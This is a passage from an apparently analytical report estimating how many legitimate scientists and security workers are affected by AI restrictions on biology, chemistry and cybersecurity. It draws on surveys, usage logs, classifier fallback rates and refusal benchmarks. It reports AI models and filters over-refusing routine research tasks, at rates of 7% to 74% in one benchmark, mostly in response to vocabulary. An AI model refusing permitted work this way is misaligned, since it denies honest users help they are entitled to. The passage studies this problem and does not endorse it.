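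In a second ISACA survey, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 90% of respondents believed that employees in their organisation were using AI. This measures whether anyone in an organisation uses AI, which can be true of almost every 50-person organisation when only 5% of people are users, as in the earlier example. The answers about purposes are a better guide to how many people use it, with 62% reporting AI use for creating written content and 49% for analysing large amounts of data. If respondents were describing their own work, at least 62% of them were users. ISACA sells training and certificates in AI auditing and AI security, so it benefits when employers think these skills are urgent.

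### Managers and auditors compared with hands-on staff

The people who answer such surveys often supervise technical work instead of doing it. In ISC2's 2025 sample, 51% were managers, directors or executives and 44% were staff without managerial duties. IT auditors and compliance officers each made up 2%. Almost three-quarters of respondents had some part in hiring decisions. The list of job roles has no entry for penetration testers, so ISC2's adoption rate can't be calculated separately for them.

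Managers may not know how their teams use chatbots, so the rates of use they report may be too low. The SANS survey allows a rough check, because 57 senior security leaders answered a separate set of questions. Of these leaders, 76% said their organisation was actively using AI for security, compared with 78% of practitioners. With only 57 leaders, the true difference could be more than ten percentage points in either direction. The two groups differed more on how much their organisations depended on AI. Among respondents whose organisations used it, 11% of practitioners called it mission-critical, but only one leader did.

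In May 2026, ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 security professionals who already used AI in their jobs, so the survey gives no adoption rate. Of these, 48% said they now spent less time on tasks that didn't involve AI. Time spent on hands-on tasks had fallen for 35% and risen for 32%. About two-thirds spent more time deciding whether to trust AI recommendations, and 63% spent more time checking AI output. If a restricted model gives these users a worse answer, they may spend extra time checking it even when they notice the error.

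### Bug-bounty hunters

Bug-bounty platforms survey the people most likely to need offensive knowledge and ask about their own use of AI. Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026) reports that 82% of more than 2,000 respondents used generative AI for hacking in 2025, up from 77% in 2024 and 64% in 2023. A restriction on offensive cybersecurity would clearly cover some of the uses they described, such as generating payloads (the part of an attack that carries out its purpose once the attacker gets in), but not others, such as tidying scan results and polishing client reports.

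Bugcrowd's respondents differ from typical penetration testers. About two-thirds hack part-time, and 88% are between 18 and 34, whereas 21% of ISC2's respondents are under 35. India and Bangladesh are the two most common countries. Salaried testers may use AI less, because their contracts can forbid them to send a client's code to an outside company. Bugcrowd sells its hackers' services, and in the report it tells potential customers that AI lets them get more testing for the same budget. If AI users were twice as likely as non-users to respond, the correction applied earlier to researchers would lower the 82% to about 70%.

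HackerOne, a rival platform, reported the same rate for the researchers it surveyed in 2025, in a press release that also previewed its own AI product for hackers. Its chief executive has since given a higher figure. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague says that nearly 90% of the company's researchers use frontier models, the most capable available, to find flaws that are new or hard to detect. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a survey, but an increase is believable. HackerOne (2026) reports that submissions about flaws in source code tripled in a year, which is consistent with more hackers using AI to read code but could have other causes.

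Wordfence, which protects WordPress websites, recorded the change during 2026 more directly, by asking everyone who reports a flaw to its bounty programme whether AI helped. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share of reports involving AI rose from 16% in the first full week of tracking, in late 2025, to about 66% in spring 2026. The 16% figure is far below Bugcrowd's 82% for 2025, but the two are compatible, because a hacker who uses AI regularly may still find a particular flaw without it.

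Wordfence counts reports, so hackers who file more of them carry more weight. If hackers who use AI file three times as many reports as the others, 66% of reports would come from only 39% of hackers. Some of the rise may also be because hackers have become more willing to admit using AI. Even so, a fourfold increase within months suggests that the number of questions per user, *q*, grew quickly in 2026. Surveys that ask only whether people use AI would barely show this growth, because most bounty hunters already used it.

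Some of this use would fall outside a commercial developer's restrictions. One hacker writing in Bugcrowd's report prefers open-source models, partly to avoid sending findings to outside AI providers. A classifier on Claude or ChatGPT doesn't affect someone using an open model, and neither company's logs record that person's questions. Removal would affect this hacker only if the open model's developer did it.

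| Source | Date | Respondents | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISC2 | May 2025 | 436 security professionals | AI security tools integrated | 30% |
| ISC2 | July–Aug 2025 | 16,029 practitioners | AI security tools integrated | 28% |
| ISACA | 2025 | Over 3,800 security professionals | AI used for threat detection | 32% |
| HackerOne | 2025 | Bug-bounty researchers | AI tools in own workflow | 70% |
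| Bugcrowd | 2025 | Over 2,000 hackers | Generative AI for hacking | 82% |
| Wordfence | Spring 2026 | Reports, not people | AI helped with the research | About 66% |
| Bromiley | 2026 | 536 security and IT staff | AI in security strategy; in red teaming | 78%; 61% |
| SANS Institute | 2026 | Security operations centres | Any AI tools; in a defined workflow | 79%; 36% |
| Mascellino | 2026 | Probably ISACA's European respondents | AI automates threat detection and response | 37% |

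For people who look for flaws or test systems, a reasonable range for *a* in late 2026 is 70% to 90%. The lower end is HackerOne's 2025 figure, and the upper end is Sprague's. For the rest of the security workforce, the range of 50% to 80% is a judgement, because the evidence is mostly about teams rather than individuals. The rates of nearly 80% from SANS are a rough ceiling, since few people will use AI in organisations that don't, and some members of a team that uses AI will not use it themselves. Both ranges include occasional users, so *q* must include them too.

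### Chemical-safety staff

Chemical safety spans so many occupations that a single adoption rate would mean little. The best available approach is to estimate each group's rate from that of people who do similar work. This is easiest for toxicologists and chemists, for whom the general range for researchers, 60% to 80%, is a fair starting point. The range fits research chemists better than those who run routine tests.

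Occupational hygienists and process-safety engineers are harder to match to a survey. Like the auditors and compliance staff in ISACA's survey, they spend much of their time preparing documents, such as risk assessments, operating procedures and training materials. But ISACA's respondents work in information technology, where people probably took up AI earlier, so 62% may be too high for hygienists and process-safety engineers. Surveys of the general workforce would be a better source if they reported these occupations separately. An average for office workers would be a poor guide to hygienists who spend half the week taking air samples.

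Emergency responders probably use AI assistants least during an incident, when they rely on printed guides, databases and phone calls to specialists. They may use assistants more for planning and training. Even if few responders use assistants during an incident, a wrong answer could do harm, because someone asking how to approach a leaking chlorine tank has little time to check it.

Any survey of safety staff would also have to separate AI assistants from other AI, such as camera systems that check whether workers are wearing helmets.

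A better count of the people who need to know about highly toxic chemicals would improve the estimate of AI users more than a better survey of AI use. The narrow American figure of about 35,000 people who regularly need this knowledge is made up of about 19,000 chemists, chemical engineers and toxicologists and about 16,000 health and safety engineers and specialists. If 70% of the first group and 50% of the second use assistants, the combined rate is 61%. Lowering the guess for safety staff to 30% gives 52%, and raising it to 70% gives 70%. The headcount, by contrast, could be off by a factor of two in either direction.

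## What usage logs and published papers show

Survey rates depend on what people remember and on who responds. Usage logs and published papers avoid these problems, because AI companies can count the messages people send and some papers contain traces of AI use. But logs rarely show who sent the messages, and most uses of an assistant leave no trace in a paper.

### Research-level messages on ChatGPT

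OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) gives the best public count of scientific questions. The company analysed a random sample of anonymised ChatGPT conversations from January to December 2025. Messages on advanced science and mathematics rose over the year from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million a week, an increase of 47%. By January 2026, nearly 1.3 million people a week were discussing these topics. If growth continued at the same rate, weekly messages would reach about 12 million by December 2026.

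Dividing 8.4 million messages by 1.3 million users gives roughly 6.5 advanced messages per user per week. This figure is narrower than *q*, the number of questions an average user asks per week, because OpenAI counts a message as advanced only if it is oriented toward research and needs graduate-level or research-level expertise to answer competently. It excludes everything else these people ask, including an average of nine requests a week for informational overviews, compared with 1.5 for typical users. Overall, they send about 3.5 times as many messages as typical users.

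An estimate that starts from 6.5 advanced messages a week has to multiply that number by the in-scope share of advanced messages, not of all messages. If a virologist sends 65 messages a week, of which 6.5 are advanced and 0.65 are in scope, the in-scope share is 1% of all messages but 10% of advanced ones. Multiplying 6.5 by 1% would make the result ten times too low, and multiplying 65 by 10% would make it ten times too high.

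The definition also misses some in-scope questions. An undergraduate who asks how botulinum toxin paralyses muscles doesn't need a graduate-level answer, and neither does a safety manager who asks what phosgene smells like. A restriction on toxins or chemical weapons could affect both questions.

OpenAI says the users include doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers, professors, students and engineers. Many, such as mathematicians checking a proof, work far from any restricted subject. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* reports that the largest field for advanced use was computer science, data science and AI. The topics also included graduate-level and research-level biology and chemistry, but the 8.4 million messages are not a count of questions from those two fields.

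A later study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 people whom OpenAI knew to be academic scientists. They worked in seven fields, including biology and chemistry, and had all joined a scheme that gives researchers free access to a paid version of ChatGPT. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, puts the number of messages at over 580,000, or about 320 per scientist. The scheme began in July 2026 and the study is dated 6 November, so each scientist sent an average of at least 17 scientific messages a week.

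That is more than two and a half times the earlier figure, partly because the study counted all scientific messages, however simple. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) reports that the study also counted messages to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The participants had applied for the scheme, so they were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues. 17 is probably too high for an ordinary researcher who uses AI every week.

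The number of separate questions is also lower than the number of messages. After about a third of their requests, scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output. If each of those requests led to one follow-up message, four messages would represent three questions.

In the same data, the share of people who use AI for a purpose can be very different from that purpose's share of messages. According to 智东西, 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, but a scientist was counted after only three such messages. For someone who sent 320 messages, that is less than 1% of them. Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication another 27%. These percentages give every scientist equal weight, so the mix of all messages could be quite different if a few people sent thousands about code.

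### Which sciences appear in Claude's logs

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) gives a better idea of how use differs between fields. It covers 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a summary by 박 (2026) on a Korean developers' forum, describes the method. One classifier picked out the scientific research sessions, and a second assigned each of them to one of 34 fields, 318 subfields and 7,262 research tasks. The researchers kept only these labels and did not read the sessions.

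In Claude's chat and office products, the largest fields were computer science (11.9% of research sessions), engineering (8.4%) and medicine (7.7%), so chemistry's share must have been below 7.7%. If the same were true of ChatGPT's advanced messages, fewer than 650,000 of the 8.4 million a week would be about chemistry, and most of those would have nothing to do with toxic agents.

Relative to their numbers, chemists and medical researchers used Claude less than other researchers, while computer scientists, mathematicians, statisticians and social scientists used it more. The difference was larger in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Computer science accounted for 32.7% of the sessions there but 4.3% of the world's researchers. An assistant can't run a chemical reaction or examine a patient, which probably explains much of this pattern. Computational biology was an exception among the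 life sciences, with heavy use for its size.

These results cast doubt on the survey-based assumption that biologists and chemists use assistants about as much as other researchers. The results and the assumption could both be true if a typical chemist who uses Claude asks it fewer questions than a typical statistician does. In that case, the general adoption rate *a* is acceptable for chemists, but their *q* should be below the average for all researchers.

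The logs may also understate biology use because of the restrictions on Fable 5. The sample includes only individual plans, so it misses scientists whose university or company pays for their account. Industrial chemists may be especially underrepresented.

Data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions in the chat and office products and 48.1% in Claude Code. Writing and communication made up 32.0% and 17.6%, respectively. Sessions are classified by the subject of the research, so a virologist's request for a statistical test on infection data counts as virology, even though a model with no knowledge of virology could often write the code just as well. The share of sessions in a field is therefore higher than the share that depends on knowledge of that field.

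박 reports that the second classifier chose the right field in 83% of 5,000 artificial test transcripts, the right subfield in 74% and the right task in 69%. That is accurate enough to compare large fields, but for a rare topic, even a low error rate can produce more false matches than correct ones. If 0.5% of sessions concern dangerous pathogens, a classifier that recognises 83% of them but wrongly adds 1% of all other sessions would put the share at 1.4%, nearly three times the true figure. To protect privacy, Anthropic publishes only categories with enough different accounts, so a speciality as small as work on select agents might not appear at all.

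### Why a task does not reveal a profession

Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for across the economy. The reports sort conversations by occupation without data on users' jobs. A model matches each conversation to the closest task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks that make up each occupation. The conversation then counts towards the occupation whose workers typically perform that task.

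If someone asks Claude to explain an antibody test result, the closest match may be a medical scientist's task, even if the person asking is a student, patient, journalist or lawyer. The method also misses some scientists, because a microbiologist who asks for help with a budget or a plotting script counts as an accountant or a programmer. In its newest report, with data up to early June 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't conclusively identify the jobs of the people making the requests.

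For that report, Anthropic also asked about 9,700 users for their occupation and linked the answers to samples of their sessions, which directly tests whether task shares can stand in for headcounts. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Treating the task share as a headcount would therefore suggest that hardly any managers use Claude. Some of the difference may come from who answered the survey, but Anthropic's explanation is that managers use Claude for tasks other than management.

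Science probably has a similar problem. O*NET also groups the life, physical and social sciences together, so even an exact share for the group would combine virologists with economists and psychologists. That share would be a poor estimate of how many biologists use Claude, and a worse estimate of *s*, the share of questions that are in scope.

Changes in the index over time are just as hard to interpret. *Learning curves*, Anthropic's March 2026 report, compares a week in February with November 2025. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, while personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. Science tasks could lose share in such a period even if every scientist asked more questions, because some questions about cell biology come from students and new users ask about other things, such as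 sports results.

Google has tried to correct for some of these errors. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, started with about 15 million interactions with Gemini models and removed those that were educational or unrelated to work. They then kept only the occupations in which research is concentrated. Because many people in those occupations are not scientists, they used another classifier to pick out the scientific work. They found that scientific occupations accounted for a larger share of Gemini use than of employment. This supports the high adoption rates in surveys, but the study still relied on what people asked rather than on information about who they were.

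Security work is even harder to find in the logs, because the newest index report gives no separate figure for it. It belongs to the index's "computer and mathematical" group, which accounted for 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026 and consists largely of coding. Security's share of conversations can be roughly estimated from headcounts, if security workers ask as many questions as others in the group. About 4% of American employees, or roughly 6 million people, have computer and mathematical jobs. The 192,900 information security analysts are about 3% of them, which would give security 1% of all conversations. With ISC2's much broader count of 1.3 million security workers, the share would be about 7%.

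Most of these conversations wouldn't involve attacks. A search for security tasks would also miss some that do, because a developer checking whether a memory error is exploitable may appear to be doing ordinary debugging.

Coding and security use is also harder to count because products divide work differently. The median chat or office-product conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session for the same purpose had one human prompt. In requests sent through Anthropic's programming interface, Claude Code splits one piece of work into many smaller calls, and the index labels each call as a separate task.

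### Traces in published papers

Unlike usage logs, papers list their authors and usually give a field. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used papers to measure how often scientists adopt foundation models, which are large pretrained models that can be reused for many purposes. They listed 1,629 of these models released by 2024 and found 522,248 papers that cite at least one. They then used a language model to classify each citation, based on the sentences around it, by whether the paper only mentioned the foundation model, used it as it was, or customised it with further training.

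By 2024, 1.5% of all publications had used or customised a foundation model, up from 0.06% in 2016. Most of the half a million papers that cite a model don't use it, so counting citations would have overestimated adoption by 160% over the previous five years.

Use of unmodified models grew fastest in chemistry and biology, by an average of 162% and 107% a year over three years, or about 18-fold and 9-fold in total. Both fields started from a very low level, and the models they adopted were mostly not assistants. The most common type in both fields was built specifically for biology, for instance to predict protein structure. Removing virology from a chatbot does not affect such models.

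Across all fields, language models accounted for 29% of the foundation models that papers used in 2024, and image models for nearly half, so around 0.4% of publications used a language model. The researchers estimate that, by 2024, scientists had adopted models with 100 billion or more parameters, a class in which they include GPT-4, fewer than 10,000 times. The 1.5% figure is useful evidence about AI as a research instrument but very limited evidence about the use of assistants.

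Word frequencies can detect help with writing, which authors rarely cite. Chatbots overuse certain words, and researchers can compare how often such a word appears in new abstracts with how often it would have appeared if the earlier trend had continued. Let *e* be the expected share of abstracts with the word and *o* the observed share. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, the assisted share *f* would have to satisfy

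$$f \geq \frac{o - e}{1 - e}$$

If 2% of abstracts should contain the word and 12% do, AI must have helped with at least 10.2% of them. The true share can be much higher, because many assisted abstracts don't contain the word. The method doesn't distinguish a light edit from an abstract that a chatbot wrote from scratch, and it misses AI use when an author deletes the telltale words.

The AI news site The Decoder reports an early estimate by researchers at the University of Tübingen and Northwestern University. They examined 14 million abstracts in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, and concluded that AI had influenced at least 10%, and up to 35% in some countries and disciplines. The 10% can only describe recent abstracts, because PubMed adds one to two million records a year and most of the 14 million must therefore be older than ChatGPT.

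The share has probably risen since then, as more researchers have taken up AI. But it is getting harder to measure, because newer models tend to use different words and people who have used chatbots for years pick up the chatbots' vocabulary.

### Why the rates are so far apart

The rates in this section and the surveys range from about 1.5% of papers to well over half of researchers, but they measure different events. Suppose researchers used AI assistants for 600 out of 1,000 papers. For 300 of these, they might have used AI only to find literature or fix code, which leaves no mark on the text. For another 200, the help with writing might have been too light to detect or limited to sections other than the abstract. The remaining 100 papers, or 10% of the total, would have abstracts with telltale wording. Perhaps 15 of the 1,000 papers, or 1.5%, would name a foundation model in their methods,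 and many of those models would analyse images.

Trišović and colleagues similarly explain why their result differs from those of surveys. A paper has to describe whatever a reader needs to interpret and repeat the work, and most uses of AI aren't needed for that. Codreanu and colleagues found the same division among users, with scientists using general assistants for analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions and classification in their own field. The specialised models are the most likely to appear in a methods section.

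Differences in timing and in what is counted also explain part of the gap. Papers published in 2024 often describe work from 2022 or 2023, before many of their authors had tried a chatbot, while the highest survey rates are from 2025 and 2026. The share of papers with traces of AI use can also differ from the share of people who use it. One doctoral student who edits a whole laboratory's abstracts can leave traces in a dozen papers, while a toxicologist in industry who asks an assistant about pesticides every day but never publishes leaves none.

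The low rates in papers are therefore not a reason to reduce *a* when estimating how many legitimate questions a restriction affects. Someone who asks about viral entry into cells to plan an experiment would normally not cite the assistant, and may not use it to write the abstract either. But word frequencies give surveys some independent support, because a tenth of biomedical authors could hardly have left chatbot vocabulary in their abstracts if only a few per cent used chatbots.

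### 1.3 million users and 13 million researchers

OpenAI's 1.3 million weekly users can be compared only loosely with the number of researchers worldwide. They equal 15% of UNESCO's 2018 total of 8.85 million researchers. If growth in researcher numbers continued at the same rate, the total would be about 13 million in 2026, and the ratio would be 10%.

Neither percentage is an adoption rate, because the denominator excludes many of the 1.3 million, such as undergraduates and engineers who only run existing systems. If half of OpenAI's group were researchers by UNESCO's definition, the ratio would fall from 10% to 5%. Counting individual researchers instead of full-time equivalents would lower it further.

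Other omissions make the ratio understate how many researchers use AI. It leaves out those who use Claude, Gemini or an open model instead of ChatGPT, and those who ask only simple questions. Because the count is weekly, it also misses about three in four of those who ask a research-level question once a month.

If all 1.3 million people were researchers, they would make up about a tenth of the world's researchers. That is a rough upper limit on the share who discussed an advanced topic with ChatGPT in a typical week in January 2026. It is far below the share who use some AI tool every week, which is probably half. It is easier to reconcile with the survey-based estimate that a little under a quarter use AI for work that draws on its scientific knowledge, because that estimate covers all assistants and includes people who ask less than once a week.

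The count also makes it unlikely that only a few enthusiasts use ChatGPT for research-level work. Even if only a fifth of the group were researchers, 260,000 researchers would be discussing advanced science or mathematics with ChatGPT every week. The count does not show how many of them work on pathogens, toxins or highly toxic chemicals, because it does not separate virologists from mathematicians.

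## What live restrictions and removal experiments show about the questions affected

A live classifier checks every request for restricted topics, so the rate at which it fires estimates *s*, the share of questions that are in scope, more closely than any survey result or log sorted by occupation. The best public example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with broad restrictions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology restriction and published the effect. Removal experiments are more useful for estimating *d*, the share of in-scope questions whose answer gets worse, because they compare the same kind of model with and without the hazardous knowledge.

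### From the launch figure to a ceiling

At launch, most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the restriction partly because the new model was better at practical scientific tasks. In one test, the model did better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, which gene therapists use to deliver genes. It had not been trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so the restriction also covered questions that gene therapists ask.

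Anthropic reported that all the safeguards together triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes the classifiers for cybersecurity and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model), so biology's share must have been smaller.

On 7 August Anthropic introduced a narrower biology classifier. The company had rewritten the rules on what to block, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. It says that biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, fell by about 85% across its products in testing. The change mainly helped clinicians and people who wanted to understand symptoms, laboratory results or coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

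These two figures give a rough ceiling. If every fallback at launch had been about biology, and 15% of them remained, the share of sessions with a biology fallback would be below

$$0.15 \times 5\% = 0.75\%$$

or about one session in 133. If half the fallbacks at launch were about cybersecurity, the ceiling would be half as high.

The reduction also suggests that the scope of a restriction matters a lot. If the test result holds in ordinary use, the launch version caused nearly seven times as many biology fallbacks as the August version. Most of the extra fallbacks affected patients, students and clinicians, few of whom appear in the headcounts of life scientists.

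### Why the true share could be higher

The 0.75% is less certain than it looks, partly because Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August it applied the figure to biology-related fallbacks in general. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the second description is accurate, fallbacks on research questions may not have fallen at all. Suppose that 60% of biology fallbacks at launch were elementary or medical and 40% were about research. Then 49% of them would remain (0.6 × 15% + 40%), and the ceiling would be about 2.5% of sessions.

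The two figures may also use different units, since the launch figure is a share of sessions and the August figure may be a count of individual fallbacks. If 100 sessions contained 1,000 fallbacks, and the new classifier eliminated 850 of them, the remaining 150 could be spread over 60 sessions. Affected sessions would then have fallen by only 40%.

A share of sessions also does not translate directly into a share of questions. Suppose 0.75% of sessions contain a fallback. If every session has 20 messages, and five are in scope in each affected session, then about 0.2% of all messages are in scope. But specialists may have longer sessions. If each affected session has 60 messages, half of them in scope, and other sessions still have 20, the share rises to 1.1%.

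An average across products can hide large differences between them. If 2% of chat sessions and 0.1% of coding sessions had a biology fallback, and coding made up 70% of all sessions, the average would be 0.67%, a third of the rate in chat. The mix of users may also have changed between June and August, because the company planned to charge subscribers extra for Fable 5 from 23 June.

The most serious problem is that people who expect to be blocked may go elsewhere. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. A biologist who loses work this way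 has a good reason to choose another model.

If nine in ten virologists left and each of the rest asked as many questions as before, virology fallbacks would fall by 90% without any change in what virologists need. The 0.75% can therefore be an upper limit only on blocked sessions among people who still use Fable 5. The share of sessions that would be in scope on an unrestricted model could be several times higher. The launch figure is less affected because users had not yet learned what the model blocked, but the first users of a new model may be unusually interested in coding or in testing its limits.

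### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Fable 5.1, released around the beginning of September, left research biology restricted. Requests about life sciences research and development still went to an Opus model.

Cybersecurity restrictions changed more. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its coding agent, to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of this reduction came from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in software. Requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and scanning compiled programs for flaws still went to an Opus model instead. These tasks are typical work for penetration testers, malware analysts and vulnerability researchers, so the remaining restrictions mainly affect that small part of the security workforce.

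The company also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, which isn't quite the same thing. If a developer removes a topic from the restricted list, questions on it are no longer restricted, even those the classifier was right to block under the old rules. An estimate for Fable 5.1 therefore needs a lower *s* as well as a smaller allowance for mistakes.

If the 60% reduction applied to all cybersecurity fallbacks at launch, the ceiling for cybersecurity would be 0.4 × 5%, or 2% of sessions. This ceiling is less reliable than the one for biology because the 60% covers only Claude Code and counts interventions per session. With both reductions, and leaving distillation aside, the ceiling for all remaining fallbacks would be between 0.75% and 2% of sessions, depending on how the original 5% was split between biology and cybersecurity.

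Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes Fable 5.2 as having strong safeguards in both fields, so the basic arrangement from June still applies.

### How much a fallback costs the user

Mythos, the version for vetted organisations, is the same underlying model as Fable, so the difference between their test scores directly measures how much the safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models on scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. This 0.7-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance, since Anthropic earlier estimated the test's standard error at about four points per model.

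The difference was larger on a coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. When a safeguard intervened during the test, an Opus model completed the task. The loss of about five points is an average over all tasks, so it was probably much larger on the tasks that triggered a classifier. If one task in ten triggered one, success on those tasks would have fallen by about 50 points.

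For specialist work, the company compares Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5.5, a weaker model, with the latter's safeguards off:

| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Rediscovering known software flaws | 89.6% | 81.3% |
| Cybersecurity scenarios | 76.3% | 67.6% |

On these tests, the weaker model scores between 2.5 and 8.7 points lower. That would make *d* quite small if the weaker model were equally willing to help.

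The loss may be greater for open-ended questions. When Anthropic's scientists compared molecular biology hypotheses without knowing which model had written them, they preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus models about 80% of the time. If they always recognised a better hypothesis and chose at random when neither was better, Mythos 5 was better in about 60% of cases and won half of the remaining 40% by chance. A researcher looking for new ideas would therefore notice a fallback far more often than a student who asks what a ribosome does.

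The public version of an Opus model has its own safeguards. For example, security teams have to apply for advanced cybersecurity help on Opus 5.5. A question that Fable hands over may therefore be restricted again, and the user may still get no answer.

### Refusals of routine research tasks

The best evidence on how often this might happen comes from *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked with 14 subject-matter experts to write 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biological hazard. One routine task, which resembles antivenom research, was to design peptides that bind to a cobra toxin. Most tasks came with data files because the researchers wanted to test agents that carry out a whole analysis.

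The evaluation covered ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Most ran in two harnesses (the software that lets a model open files and run programs), which made 16 combinations, and each combination attempted every task three times. The models included Opus 4.8, which was Fable 5's fallback at launch, but not Fable 5 itself.

The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of attempts at routine tasks, and Opus models had the highest refusal rates. Anthropic described the fallback to Opus 4.8 as a far better experience than an outright refusal. That is true when Opus answers, but a virologist whose question resembles the routine tasks may be quite likely to get a second refusal.

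The company's automated filter caused most refusals. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself declined 4%. Verified access could therefore restore most of the lost help.

In nearly every combination, the refusal rate was higher for routine tasks than for tasks with a concealed hazard. The gap widened from biosafety level 1 to level 3, so people who work with more dangerous organisms seem to be affected more. The two refusal rates also had a correlation of 0.91 across the combinations, which Wintermute and colleagues take to mean that the filters react mostly to vocabulary. If they are right, many refusals block honest users while adding little safety.

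These rates can't be used to estimate *s*, because the researchers chose tasks that often contained words such as "toxin" or "pathogen", and most biologists' questions contain neither. If 2% of a biologist's tasks resembled those in the benchmark, a 44% refusal rate would affect just under 1% of that biologist's tasks. The rates also don't measure how many refusals were mistakes, because the researchers deliberately left open whether a developer should accept every routine task. The researchers work at American Wetware and LatchBio, and LatchBio sells data-analysis software to biologists, so it would gain from looser filters.

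The same rate of blocking also does more harm when people use agents, because a block at any step can spoil a whole analysis. This probably explains little of the result in this benchmark, where the filters mostly acted on the initial request, but it could matter in longer projects.

*RefusalBench* (2026) isolates the effect of the biological subject more carefully. It tests 19 models on prompts in groups of three that differ only in the biological target, such as a harmless human protein or one linked to a pathogen. If a model answers one prompt in a group and refuses another, the target must be the reason. *RefusalBench* also notes that developers advertise falling rates of false refusals although no shared evidence exists for scientific tasks. The 85% reduction for Fable 5 is one such figure, since it comes from the company's own testing.

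### Verified access is small beside the professions

Verified access can reduce the loss to honest users, but only for those who enrol. OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber, its scheme for security workers, in February 2026. The company's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that while OpenAI adjusts its safeguards, they may affect developers and security professionals.

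In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the scheme was expanding to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. The expansion was still under way, so these figures are not an enrolment count. If "thousands" means 5,000, the scheme would cover about 0.1% of ISC2's 5.5 million security workers. A fairer comparison is with the 55,000 to 270,000 people who may specialise in offensive work, in which case the scheme would cover 2% to 9%. Adding 300 teams of ten would raise this to between 3% and 15%, if every member were such a specialist.

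With basic approval under the scheme, safeguards interrupt security work on existing models less often. Only the highest levels included GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, which could analyse compiled software without its source code, a central task for malware analysts. OpenAI initially offered that model to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

Anthropic gives figures for organisations, not individual users. It says it extended Project Glasswing, which gives defenders of important software access to Mythos models, to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. If each had 20 users, that would be 3,000 people. In biology, the company at first planned to admit a small number of researchers to its access programme. When Fable 5.1 came out, the Life Sciences Verification Program had its first participants, and only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos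 5.1. The company had expanded the programme by November, but its coverage is unknown without an enrolment figure. Even 1,000 participants would be 0.2% to 1.3% of the 80,000 to 600,000 people who may regularly need to know how pathogens or toxins work.

In 2026, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for one year. The head of a laboratory at a university or nonprofit institute has to apply and can then add other members. Even if life scientists took every subscription, that would cover at most 0.5% of the estimated 2 to 4 million life scientists worldwide. The subscriptions don't lift the restrictions, and researchers in biology and chemistry still have to use Opus models.

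The company's free-credit programme also subsidises use without granting verified access. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) names 20 partner organisations and says the company has supported hundreds of projects in fields from medicine to mathematics. Counting these projects or the 10,000 subscriptions as verified users would greatly overstate how many people can get unrestricted answers.

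A small scheme can cover a larger share of questions than of people, because heavy users have the most reason to apply. Suppose that 2% of specialists enrol and that each asks ten times as many questions as a specialist who doesn't. They would ask about 17% of all questions (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.98)). The other 83% would come from people who had not applied, did not qualify or were still waiting.

### Accuracy after filtering and unlearning

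The cost of removal is harder to observe than that of a classifier, because nothing counts the affected questions. Researchers measure it with tests, usually in multiple-choice form. Raw scores understate the loss because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If *p* is the observed accuracy and the model guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know, the share of questions it really knows is

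$$k = \frac{p - 0.25}{0.75}$$

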